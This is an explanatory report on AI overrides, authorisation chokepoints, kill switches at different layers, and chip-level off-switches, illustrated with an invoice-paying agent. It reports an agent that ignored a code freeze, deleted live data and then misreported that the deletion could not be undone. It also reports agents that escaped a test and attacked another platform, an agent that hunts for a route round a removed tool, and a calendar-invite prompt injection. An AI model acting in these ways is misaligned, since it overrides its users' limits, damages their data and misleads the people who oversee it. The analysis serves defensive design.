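# Manual overrides and authorisation chokepoints for AI systems, and the case for a specialist AI regulator

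## What is an override, and what is an authorisation chokepoint?

A manual override is a control that lets a person interrupt, reverse or replace what a running AI system is doing. An authorisation chokepoint, or gate, is a point that an action cannot pass until an authorised person or body approves it. Both ideas are old. Escalators have stop buttons, and many firms want a second signature on a large cheque. But companies now give AI a different kind of work. Until a few years ago, most AI systems produced text, scores or pictures, and a person decided what to do with them. Many now pay bills, change databases and send messages, so a mistake can take effect before anyone has seen it.

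Engineers call such a system an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines an agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its surroundings, for instance by creating files or handing work to other agents, "with little to no human oversight". In practice, the degree of human involvement varies. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people halt machines, describes a range from tools that only propose an action to systems that work continuously and leave people only an override.

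### What happens when nobody acts

An override has no effect until a person uses it, whereas a chokepoint blocks an action until a person approves it. If everyone responsible for an agent has gone home, the override does not stop the agent, but an action that needs approval at a chokepoint does not happen. An override therefore relies on people to notice trouble, and the damage grows if they are slow. A chokepoint causes delay, because harmless actions wait for approval along with harmful ones.

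A chokepoint blocks access unless it has been permitted, a default long established in computer security. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out design principles that universities still teach. The lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* summarise one of them, "fail-safe defaults", as basing access "on permission rather than exclusion". Another, "complete mediation", requires a check on every access. If an agent has a second route to the bank that skips the approval step, the company does not really have a chokepoint.

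An authorisation chokepoint can easily lose its default of blocking an action until someone approves it. If a gate releases a payment when nobody has answered within an hour, it has become an override, because the payment goes ahead unless someone stops it in that time. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of slides on agents from a programming course, has a rule against this: "Never convert 'operator unavailable' into implied permission."

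Some proposed emergency stops, however, work like a gate, halting the system unless someone allows it to run. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests that each data-centre chip could need a message from the authorities every minute and stop working without it. This is closer to a permission that someone has to keep renewing, although most people would call it a kill switch.

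### Where output becomes action

"Stopping the AI" can mean stopping the model or stopping the program that carries out its requests. The model is the trained part of the system, and by itself it can only take in text or other data and produce output. As Perez explains, a model asked to send an email produces a request, and the email goes out only if another program, which has access to the mail account, carries out the request. That program gets its access through credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let software use an account or service. Because the program is ordinary software, its owner can stop it by revoking the credential, closing the account or cutting the connection, whatever the model produces next.

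Telling the model to stop is a much weaker measure. UT Austin's slides use a case from July 2025, when the software-business community SaaStr was building an application with an agent on the coding platform Replit. On the ninth day, despite repeated instructions to change nothing, the agent ran a destructive database command that erased live records on about 1,200 executives and about 1,200 companies. It then reported that nobody could undo the damage, but the restore worked. The freeze was only an instruction to the model, and the program still held a working credential for both the test database and the live one. Nobody had built an override or a chokepoint, such as a check in the code that rejected the command or a credential that opened only the test database.

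For the same reason, engineers want the override out of the agent's reach. Casper and Mindermann (2026) cite advice from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority that kill switches must run separately from the agent, where it cannot tamper with them.

### An agent that pays invoices

A hypothetical example shows how differently an override and an authorisation chokepoint perform. A company has an agent that reads suppliers' invoices, matches them to orders and pays them through the company's bank. In one version, a clerk can see the payments go out and can press a button to halt the agent. In the other, there is no button, but any payment above £10,000 waits for a manager's approval.

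| What goes wrong | Halt button | Approval above £10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads £4,800.00 as £480,000 and pays at once | Too late, unless the bank is slow | Caught, if the manager compares the sum with the invoice |
| The agent pays the same £900 invoice every four minutes | Caught once the clerk notices; earlier payments have gone | Missed: every payment is below the limit |
| A fraudster poses as a supplier and bills £9,500 | Missed: the payment looks ordinary | Missed: just below the limit |
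| Over some weeks the agent starts to accept invoices with no matching order | Missed, unless the clerk watches the pattern | Only the large ones reach the manager |
| The agent leaves a genuine invoice unpaid | Missed: there is no payment to halt | Missed: there is no payment to approve |

If the £900 payment repeats every four minutes, the company has lost £13,500 by the time a clerk notices an hour later. If the fault begins in the evening and nobody looks for twelve hours, the loss is £162,000, even though the button works throughout. How much an override saves therefore depends on how fast the harm accumulates and how long people take to notice and react. The approval limit caps each unapproved payment at £10,000 but does not cap the number of payments, so the company could still lose any amount through small ones. A limit on the day's total would close part of that gap.

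Two of these errors closely resemble cases among the six failed stops that Perez describes. In one, an agent liquidates an investment portfolio faster than the owner can read the confirmations, and unwinding completed trades is slow, costly and incomplete. An override is nearly useless there, and a gate before the first sale would have worked better. In the other, an ordinary assistant drifts beyond its task one reasonable step at a time, and no single step would justify a halt. A gate also handles drift badly, because the approver too sees one step at a time.

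Both devices can delay payments when nothing is wrong. If the clerk halts the agent over a false alarm, every honest supplier waits. A supplier with a genuine bill for £30,000 also waits if the manager is on holiday. The £10,000 threshold is a guess about which errors matter, and payment size is only one possible reason to require approval. Singapore's guidance, as Casper and Mindermann report it, names four: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and boundaries that the user has set. A rule that held every first payment to a new bank account might have stopped the £9,500 fraud.

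### Kill switches and safe states

"Kill switch" is the popular name for an emergency override that halts a system completely. The image comes from factories, where, Nitzberg told Hall, one big switch shuts off all the machines. In the same article, Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School prefers "an ecosystem of actions" that can stop, isolate or safely degrade a system. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill still in committee in mid-September, keeps the popular name but proposes a similar range of actions. It would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. It also lists milder steps for officials to consider, including slowing the system, disabling one capability and moving whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version.

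Engineers have been moving the same way with agents. Casper and Mindermann describe a "containment ladder" from IBM, which starts by limiting how often an agent may use its tools, then isolates sensitive resources, and keeps an irrecoverable kill switch for critical cases. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, lets users of its coding agent redirect the work midway without abandoning it, which is also an override, though not a kill switch.

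The aim of any override is to reach a safe state, in which the halted system does no further harm. The European Union's AI Act, the bloc's main law on AI, requires that high-risk systems can halt in a safe state, but Perez points out that the requirement is rarely specific about what counts as one. The invoice agent shows why it needs to be. Suppose the agent has already sent the bank sixty payments for the next morning. The clerk presses the button and the agent stops, but the bank still makes all sixty payments on schedule. Or suppose the agent stops after paying a bill but before recording the payment in the accounts. It then pays the same bill again when someone restarts it. A safe state here would mean that somebody has cancelled the queued payments and knows which bills the company has paid. More generally, Perez points out that a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and sent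 instructions, and that a clean stop has to close each of them.

How far an override reaches also depends on who runs the model. People can halt an AI system at several layers, from the program down to the chips, but only at layers they control. The companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, mostly run them on servers they own or rent, and can cut off access there. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download, the developer cannot cut off access to other people's copies. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) notes that developers of open-weight chatbots generally have no oversight once others deploy them, and that users can remove built-in controls by further training.

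For open-weight models, the useful chokepoint comes earlier. A chokepoint can be placed before a release or even a training run, as well as before a single payment, and the decision to publish the weights is the last one the developer controls. That decision is important because the best open-weight models are only 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, according to the Singapore Consensus.

### Oversight, control and guardrails

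Laws and company policies more often use the term "human oversight", which is broader and vaguer. Manheim and Homewood reviewed how writers on management and on AI use it, found little consistency, and proposed separating control from oversight. Control is operational and acts before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. Oversight either comes afterwards or is part of policy and governance, and it detects failures, repairs them or gives people reasons to avoid the next one. They class shutdown procedures and human approval within an automated process as control, so by their definitions the halt button and the £10,000 limit are controls, while the auditor who checks the payments at the end of the month is doing oversight.

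The auditor is still worth having, because the £9,500 fraud gets past both devices and only a later check will find it. Manheim and Homewood give bank fraud as an example of harm that people can sometimes put right afterwards, since banks catch some of it in time to reverse the transaction. But oversight meant to prevent harm needs a control to act through. For example, an alarm that detects strange payments does not prevent losses if the person it alerts cannot halt the payments.

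The boundary between control and oversight is less firm than the definitions suggest. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a production line with a human inspector at the end. The inspector is a control if the line is described as a single system that includes them, but a form of oversight if the inspection is described as a separate check on an automated line. They leave the choice to management and ask only that the company document it. Perez distinguishes stopping from oversight. Stopping is narrower, because it is meant for when ordinary safeguards have failed, but in one respect broader, because a machine can stop itself and call a person afterwards.

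"Guardrail" is an even looser term. People use it for filters on a model's output, rules written into its instructions and company policies. The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), which announces a study of AI guardrails, asks whether the concept is too simple and draws on safety engineering for more specific strategies. Safety engineers commonly use a hierarchy of controls, which ranks measures against a hazard, with those that depend least on human care at the top. The best measure is to remove the hazard, followed by replacing it with something less dangerous, engineered barriers, procedures and training, and finally protective equipment, which limits injury if the other measures fail.

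The ranking fits the invoice agent only loosely. At the top would be an agent that prepares payments but has no credential to make them. A simpler program that pays only exact matches would be a substitute. A bank account that refuses payments to unknown recipients is an engineered barrier. The halt button and the approval limit fall between two levels because they are engineered mechanisms that depend on a clerk watching the agent and a manager reading the requests. Both are therefore best kept for the risk that remains after the company has decided how much power the agent needs.

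### Four questions about any stop

Perez argues that the image of a switch hides most of what has to be decided, and replaces it with four questions. Under technical affordances, Perez asks what people can stop, how quickly, and what damage the stop itself would do. Interruption authority covers who may stop it, and over whose objection. Epistemic triggers cover what evidence is enough to justify a stop, and epistemic standing covers whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence.

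For the invoice agent, the button settles part of the first question and none of the others. The company still has to decide whether the clerk may halt all payments without asking the finance director, and whether two identical payments are enough reason to do so or whether it takes five. The real supplier may know the most about the fraud but has no access to the system, so somebody must be ready to believe the supplier's phone call. Nearly the same questions apply to a chokepoint: what the gate holds back, who may open it, on what evidence and on whose word.

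The answers become political at the scale of a whole model. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026 after an order from the US government, it clearly had the means to cut access, but according to Perez the other three matters were all in dispute. Companies have reasons to hesitate, since shutting a system down carries competitive and operational costs, as Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told Hall. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Another candidate for holding such power is a specialist AI regulator, a public body whose main task is AI and which can make rules, inspect, and order or forbid. Whoever holds the power to halt or approve can prevent serious harm but can also shut down a lawful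 business or a service that many people rely on, so who holds it matters as much as how the device is designed.

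## Where can an AI system be stopped, and what does each stop leave running?

A working AI agent depends on several organisations. For the invoice agent, one company may run the model, another may rent out the server that holds the program, and a bank issues the payment credentials. All three need chips, network connections and electricity. People can halt the agent at any of these points, but Perez lists six of them and finds that halting it at any one leaves part of the system running.

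*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls these points "intervention levels". Each level has an owner with technical control of the switch, who may not be the AI's developer. Each also allows narrow and broad actions. A network engineer can block one address or cut the connections between many, and a data-centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole site. Broader actions disrupt more people unconnected to the incident.

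### From a single tool to a data centre

The narrowest stop takes away one tool or permission. If the company removes the invoice agent's payment tool, the agent can still read invoices and match them to orders, and no other software is affected. But as Perez points out, the agent may look for another way to finish the task. An agent that still has a web browser and the bank password could pay through the bank's website.

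Revoking the credential closes that route, because the bank then refuses the password whichever tool submits it. Any other software that uses the same password also loses access, so if a company gave its agent the payroll system's login, revoking it would stop wage payments too. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a commercial product that blocks credentials, Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft. An operator can halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Salesforce promises that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but that can be true only for accounts the product controls, so the agent could still use a password it had picked up elsewhere.

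The model provider can stop answering one customer or withdraw the model from everyone. A customer's program keeps running, along with any tool requests already under way, and may be able to switch to another provider's model. The provider can limit the stop to a particular group of users only if it can identify them. The US order to Anthropic in June 2026 covered only foreign nationals, but the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the two models from everybody.

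A firewall or an internet provider can block traffic to and from the agent's machine at the network layer. The operator of a website under attack can block the agent's traffic to that site without anyone's permission. The program can still change any files it can reach behind the block. Blocking an address also cuts off everyone else who shares it, which may be a whole office.

At the hardware level, a cloud operator can shut down the server running the program, but someone can start the program again on another. Cutting the electricity stops everything on the site, including the work of unrelated customers, and Perez warns that it may destroy the logs that investigators need. Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that a local cut-off is probably "technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable, but that doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible.

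| Layer | What the stop cuts | Who controls it | Narrow and broad versions | Collateral harm | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool or permission | The agent's use of a tool | The company using the agent | One function; all tools | Small: the task stalls | The model, the program and its other tools |
| Credentials | Access to an account or service | The company, or the service that issued them | One key; every key the company holds | Other software with the same key fails | The program, and accounts with other keys |
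| Provider's access controls | The model's answers | The model provider | One account; all users | Honest users lose the service | The program, requests already sent, rival models |
| Network | Traffic to and from a machine | Network operators, internet providers, the site under attack | One address; many networks | Others on the same addresses lose their connection | Work inside the machine, and copies elsewhere |
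| Chip | Computation | The machine's operator; with a built-in off-switch, also whoever issues permission | One chip; every chip that needs the same permission | Other work on those chips stops | Copies on other chips |
| Data centre | Servers or electricity | The site's operator or the power company | One server; the whole site | All customers there lose service, and logs may be lost | Copies elsewhere |

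None of these stops can reverse a completed payment or recall a sent email. They also work only if the chip's owner is willing to act and within reach. A stolen or smuggled chip has no such owner, which is the main reason some researchers want to build the switch into the chip itself.

### A chip that needs permission to work

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives a detailed design for a chip that stops by itself unless it keeps receiving permission. The design is based on the premise that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place.

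The design scatters thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each AI chip. Each block performs a simple but essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or directing data left or right. It also has a counter, called the usage allowance, which falls by one with each operation and is at zero when the chip powers up. Whenever the counter is at zero, the block stops doing its part and the chip's calculations go wrong.

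To refill the counter, the block generates a nonce, which is a random single-use number. The chip's owner sends the nonce to an authoriser, such as a regulator. If the authoriser agrees, it uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that nonce. The block checks the signature against a matching public key, wired permanently into the circuit, and adds to its allowance. An old licence can't be reused because the next nonce will be different. Petrie puts the chance that a new 128-bit nonce matches any of 36 trillion earlier ones at about 1 in 10²⁵. A thief can't extract the signing key from the chip because the chip holds only the public key.

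The large number of blocks is meant to defeat physical attack, because a thief would have to disable thousands of separate circuits without damaging the working parts beside them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, only 0.5% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

When a new licence is withheld, however, the chip keeps running until it has used up its allowance. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection does not halt legitimate work. If a three-day licence arrives an hour before the authoriser decides to stop a dangerous system, the system can run for almost three more days. The counter measures operations, not hours, so a chip working at half speed would last twice as long. Mark Nitzberg proposed to Hall a signal every minute, which would stop the chip far sooner, but a brief network fault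 would then also halt every honest user. Licensing chips is therefore better suited to making stolen chips worthless than to stopping an emergency, when a cooperative operator can cut the power.

### What remains unbuilt

Nobody has built a working chip with a built-in off-switch. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware controls on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Cloud companies can already suspend a customer's access, so that control gets the top rating. Off-switches inside chips and remote disabling are two steps lower, at "requires R&D", meaning they are plausible but lack working prototypes. Some of the parts exist in Nvidia's H100, which can check that its built-in software is genuine and prove this to an outsider. But Nvidia designed those features to isolate cloud customers from one another, not to resist someone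 with physical access to the chip.

Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to 4 years and that the new chips would take another 4 years to become widespread. Even a project that began today would therefore need about five and a half to eight years, and it could not add security blocks to chips already sold. Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for each block, because defences against voltage tampering and against attackers who measure power use take up space.

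How strong the protection must be depends on the attacker. Ansari expects commercial firms to look mainly for software flaws, and well-funded criminal groups to disturb a chip's voltage or measure its power use. A government laboratory could edit a chip's circuits, but not on thousands of chips one by one, so it would do better to plant a flaw at the factory that ends up in every chip. Ansari concludes that the switch can be breakable as long as it makes cheating more expensive than complying for firms and criminals, and leaves traces that inspectors can find if a state cheats.

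Milder versions would do less damage when they fail. Under a RAND proposal called offline licensing, a chip with an expired licence falls back to 1% of its normal performance, and Ansari notes that Intel already sells a product that unlocks chip features by licence. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) prefers another RAND idea, "fixed set", which it calls much narrower and less controversial. Fixed set would leave each chip working but prevent buyers from linking many exported chips into a supercomputer. Advances in distributed training are weakening that barrier, though. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, over ordinary internet connections.

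### The switch as a target

An off-switch for a large share of the world's AI chips would be a tempting target. Petrie acknowledges that someone who stole the signing keys could license any chip, and that someone who destroyed every copy of the keys could disable the chips permanently. An attacker could also cut the connection to the authoriser and wait for the allowances to run out. That connection would carry heavy traffic. In Petrie's example, a million chips each have a thousand blocks that renew their licences twice a day, so the authoriser signs two billion licences daily, or about 23,000 a second.

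The remedies partly work against each other. Petrie recommends keeping backup keys in several places, but each backup is another key that could be stolen. Petrie also recommends that several independent parties sign each licence, so that one stolen key is useless. But if five parties must all sign, any one of them can halt the chips by refusing or being offline. Requiring only three of the five signatures would help, and using separate keys for separate batches of chips would limit how much one attack can reach, but these measures would not remove the danger entirely.

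Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises another open problem, that a misaligned AI might use the switch to shut off other AI systems. The US National Security Agency's Clipper chip is also a discouraging precedent. It contained a back door for government officials and had severe privacy and security flaws, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024). The comparison is imperfect, because the Clipper chip put private data at risk, whereas the main risk from an off-switch is a mass outage, which may well be worse for a hospital that relies on AI.

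Even with better engineering, remote disabling would give the few countries that produce advanced chips, above all the United States, power over everyone who buys them, and Ansari expects many states to find that politically unacceptable. Europe is already wary. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, quotes Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission, who said in June that one aim of its technology policy was to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. Several governments could share control of the licences, but Ansari found no detailed design for that.

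### A criminal with an account

The right stop depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that officials ask where the trouble comes from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who owns that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked.

Suppose a criminal pays for an account with a commercial AI provider and uses the model to break into companies' networks. Once the provider notices, it can suspend the account within minutes, because it knows which account the requests come from and runs the model on its own servers. The suspension harms nobody else unless the criminal has hijacked an honest firm's account. Feldgoise and colleagues also mention blocking the criminal's internet address, blocking the program that connects to the model, and disconnecting chips. These measures are less targeted, because many people may share the address and a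 chip in a large data centre may serve hundreds of customers. Disconnecting a chip also wouldn't stop the criminal, whose next request would go to another one.

Checking that the stop worked is harder. The criminal can open a new account under a false name or move to another provider, and any attack software the model has already written still works. A provider that records who makes each request could look for the same person behind a new name, but it could not follow that person to a competitor. *Beyond Training* (2026), a comparison of controls on the use of models with controls on hardware, notes that a model provider can tie an identity to every request, whereas a company that rents out computing power checks customers only account by account.

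### An agent on unknown servers

Suppose an agent has escaped from a test and is running on servers its developer does not know about. It matters a great deal whether the agent still sends requests to the developer's model or has taken a copy of the model. In the first case, the developer can stop answering once it identifies the agent's requests, which can take time. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. According to Perez, OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until then, Hugging Face did not know which company to ask to halt the agents at their source.

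Axios reports that OpenAI has since introduced an AI monitor that alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, and that staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI believes the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The shared store of software through which the agents coordinated was another point of intervention, missing from Perez's six. Closing it would have cut the agents off from each other but left each one running.

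If the agent has its own copy of the model, the developer's access controls are useless, and someone has to find the machines it runs on. Vermeer told Hall that existing security tools could contain such a system as long as defenders know where it is. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and working out who was behind the attack emerged as a key need. In the likely response, victims would block addresses, banks and other services would revoke stolen credentials, and cloud companies would save the logs and shut down servers, possibly in a dozen countries.

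The nearest precedent is Conficker, a computer worm that spread from November 2008. Containing it took voluntary cooperation between antivirus firms, internet service providers and the organisations that register web addresses. Perez quotes one participant who recalled that the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Every firm that receives an urgent shutdown request must also check that it is genuine. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down and handed its administrator's powers to a stranger who had only copied the owner's display name.

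Tracking the location of chips would help only a little. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some way to verify where advanced AI chips are, through inspections, company statements or signals from the chip. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia had privately called this possible, although its industry association had described the requirement as "potentially infeasible". Location data could reveal that a chip had been smuggled into the wrong country, but not that a chip in a respectable data centre was running an escaped agent, because it gives no information about the software.

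### Open-weight copies

Anyone can run a private copy of an open-weight model without the model escaping or being stolen. Whoever runs the copy controls the program, the tools and usually the machine, and Ansari notes that the developer cannot patch it. Outsiders can intervene only through the systems they own. For example, a bank can still refuse a password, and an internet provider can still cut a connection.

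However, many people who use open-weight models run them through a hosting company rather than at home. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's service for software developers handled at the end of March. Fireworks can suspend a customer just as OpenAI can, but its customer can take the same model to another host or a private machine and carry on.

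How much this gap in control matters depends on how good the open models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag as the time between a publicly available closed model first reaching the same score on a common index and the open model's weights becoming public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, which is Chinese, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026. By 3 December, no better open model had been released and the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag at about four months, based partly on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

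Suppose a company withdraws its newest model because it proves dangerously good at hacking power stations. If open models keep to this pace, one with a similar general score will appear two to six months after the withdrawn model's release, and nobody will be able to withdraw that one. A general score does not measure hacking, so open models could take longer to match that particular skill, or less time if someone trains one specifically for it. Either way, withdrawing the closed model gives people time to repair weak systems but does not provide lasting safety.

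Chips that needed permission to run could in principle stop a private copy too, but its owner could use older chips without this control. Barnett and Scher say the spread of capable models could limit any worldwide off-switch, but leave open how much spread would make one infeasible.

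## How would an authorisation chokepoint be built?

Stopping an agent after it has acted leaves something running or some damage done, whichever layer people stop it at. A gate intercepts the action earlier, between the model's request and the program that carries it out. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on how to control that step, and treats whatever the model produces as a proposal. Something outside the model has to decide whether the proposal takes effect, because training makes a model likely, but not certain, to follow its rules, and a hidden instruction in an email can mislead it.

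### One payment, step by step

Suppose the invoice agent is to pay a paper supplier £14,200. The model produces a request containing the amount, the supplier's account number and the invoice number. Only a separate program, which engineers call a policy enforcement point, holds the bank credential, so every payment request has to go through it to reach the bank.

The enforcement point first checks the agent's identity, then looks up who started the task and what limits that person set. Surapani and colleagues consider a valid password insufficient. One of their seven requirements for a sound system is that every action must trace back to a human, however many agents have passed the task along.

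Next, the enforcement point compares the request with the company's policy. It rejects a payment to anyone not on the supplier list and allows a £900 payment that matches an order. The £14,200 payment is over the £10,000 limit, so it waits for the manager's approval. The company could also use a risk score to send some smaller payments to the manager, such as when the agent has just read an email from a stranger. But Surapani and colleagues warn that a score must not replace fixed prohibitions, so a payment to an unknown recipient would still be rejected even if its risk score were low.

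If the manager approves, the approval must cover only this payment. One way to ensure this is to store a digital fingerprint of the request with the approval. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if any character of the request changes. Just before paying, the enforcement point computes the fingerprint again. If the agent has changed the account number since the approval, the codes differ and the payment fails. The approval also works only once, so the agent can't use it to pay the same bill repeatedly. It expires after a set time, such as an hour, because the supplier may withdraw the bill. If the manager never answers, the request fails.

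Finally, the enforcement point logs the request, the rule applied, the manager's decision and the result in a record that the agent cannot alter. It also logs refusals, since a run of refused payments may be the first sign of fraud. Many companies seem to lack such a record. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems.

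### What the approver is lending

Many systems prompt the manager with "Allow this action?" Surapani and colleagues argue that this recreates the problem the gate was meant to solve. In computer science, a "confused deputy" is a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. A manager who clicks "yes" to a vague question can become a confused deputy too, authorising the use of the company's bank account without knowing the purpose.

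They want the prompt to show the operation, its target and details, the kinds of data involved, the sources that influenced the request and the limits of the task. The approver should be able to approve once, narrow the permission, edit the details or refuse. For the payment to the paper supplier, the most useful detail might be that the account number came from an email that arrived this morning and differs from the one on the last twelve invoices. If the prompt showed only the amount and the supplier's name, the payment would look routine. Even a good prompt works only if the manager reads it, which depends partly on how many other prompts are waiting.

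One approver may not be enough for the most serious actions, because that person could be careless or corrupt, or their password could be stolen. Under two-person approval, the gate opens only after two authorised people approve the same request. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper on computer security called this "separation of privilege" and compared it to a bank's safe-deposit box, which needs two keys. The approvals have to come from two different people, not just two accounts, or one manager with two logins could open the gate alone. Whoever started the request should not be one of the two, and the agent must not be able to use either approver's login.

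How much a second approver adds depends on how independently they judge. Suppose each approver wrongly passes one bad request in ten. Both will pass it one time in a hundred if they judge separately, but the rate stays at one in ten if the second signs because the first has signed. Requiring two approvers also adds delay. If each is available 90% of the time, both are available only 81% of the time. Accepting any two of three approvers raises that to 97%, but if a bad request can go to all three, its chance of collecting two signatures rises from 1% to 2.8%.

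### Small permissions that someone can withdraw

A gate has less to catch if the agent's access is already limited. The principle of least privilege gives each program only the access its task requires. Surapani and colleagues apply it to agents by limiting which tools an agent has, allowing each tool only at steps that need it, and restricting what details the agent may fill in, how much data comes back, and how much of its authority it may pass to another agent.

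In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. The agent hands the booking to a second agent, which finds a fare of $847. The second agent should receive permission to pay for that user's flight to Tokyo on that date, up to $1,500, and nothing else. The gate can block a flight to Osaka or a charge of $1,600, but it would still allow a $1,400 ticket because "cheapest" is not among the limits. Surapani and colleagues consider turning an ordinary sentence into limits that a program can check one of the hardest unsolved problems in the field. Another model could write the limits, but a misleading email might cause it to make them too loose.

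Narrow permissions also protect against attacks that nobody has recognised. In another of their examples, a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one calendar invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The assistant follows the instruction and requests permission to read the salary from the personnel system and then to send the email. The gate does not have to detect the attack to refuse both requests, because summarising meetings requires neither the personnel system nor outgoing mail.

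Permissions must also end when the task does, or sooner if the user withdraws them. Suppose a user gives an agent an hour to query a database, changes their mind after 45 minutes, and the agent sends another query at minute 50. The agent's credential is valid for ten more minutes, so a gate that checks only the expiry time will let the query through. The gate should therefore check at every request whether the permission is still in force. This check won't cancel a query that was already running when the user changed their mind, which only the database can do, or withdraw any permission the agent has passed to other agents. Surapani and colleagues found no standard mechanism for withdrawing authority mid-task in the work they reviewed.

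### No way round

All of this fails if the agent can reach the bank another way. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan et al., 2026), a paper on gates for robots, proves that no unapproved command can reach the robot if the robot accepts commands only from the gate. Any command that reaches the robot must have come through the gate, and the gate forwards only commands that it has approved.

In practice, it is hard to ensure that an agent can make payments only through the enforcement point. An office agent may also be able to reach the bank through a web browser, a colleague's saved password or a second agent with its own access. The company can come close to preventing this by giving the bank credential only to the enforcement point and asking the bank to refuse payment instructions from anywhere else.

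The location of the enforcement point also matters. A check close to the model has more information about the task than one at the bank or mail server, but is easier to bypass. In the salary example, a check at the mail server receives only a valid credential and an outside address, so it must either block all outside mail or let this message through. A check in the program that runs the agent can establish that the request came from a calendar invitation, but it cannot stop a second agent from contacting the mail server directly. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks at several points.

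Even a gate that agents cannot bypass checks requests one at a time, so it can miss harm that comes from combining them. For example, an agent that is allowed to read a confidential file and to send email could leak the file by doing one after the other. Some research systems track where information came from and block it from leaving. But an assistant with access to someone's calendar, location and contacts can also work out things that none of these sources reveals alone. Of the seven requirements, existing tools do least well at limiting what an agent may learn by combining permitted sources.

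### A test on a simulated robot

Qin and colleagues tested their gate in a simulation of a robot arm on a mobile base. In one experiment, the robot's agent requested medium- and high-risk actions in a space shared with people, sometimes with human approval and sometimes without. The gate blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval. Without the gate, all of these requests went ahead.

However, the computer drew the approvals at random and no person took part, so the experiment tested whether the gate follows the approval signal, not whether a human would give the right one. The perfect score is also less surprising than it looks, because this gate was the only component that checked for approval.

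The gate did less well in the other trials, letting through 17 of 507 unauthorised requests of various kinds. These passed because the gate's rules missed something about the context, such as an action that was allowed in one setting but not in another, and not because they bypassed the gate. The gate refused none of the 493 legitimate requests, but Qin and colleagues expect false refusals in real use because the simulation drew an unusually clear line between allowed and forbidden actions.

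Authorising an action before it started also did not keep the robot safe while it was under way. The researchers introduced problems after an action had begun, for instance by having a person walk up to the robot. Two rival designs that check only before an action were just as good at blocking unauthorised requests but detected none of these problems. The full system, which also monitored actions in progress, still missed 38.7% of them. A robot would therefore still need an override even if its authorisation check were perfect.

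### What deserves a gate

Automatic checks are fast. The simulated gate took less than a millionth of a second per request, and Surapani and colleagues estimate that more elaborate checks of task and context could take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. For a job with 200 requests, automatic checks of a tenth of a second each would add 20 seconds, while five-minute reviews by a person would add almost 17 hours. So a company can check every request automatically, but it has to choose which ones a person reviews.

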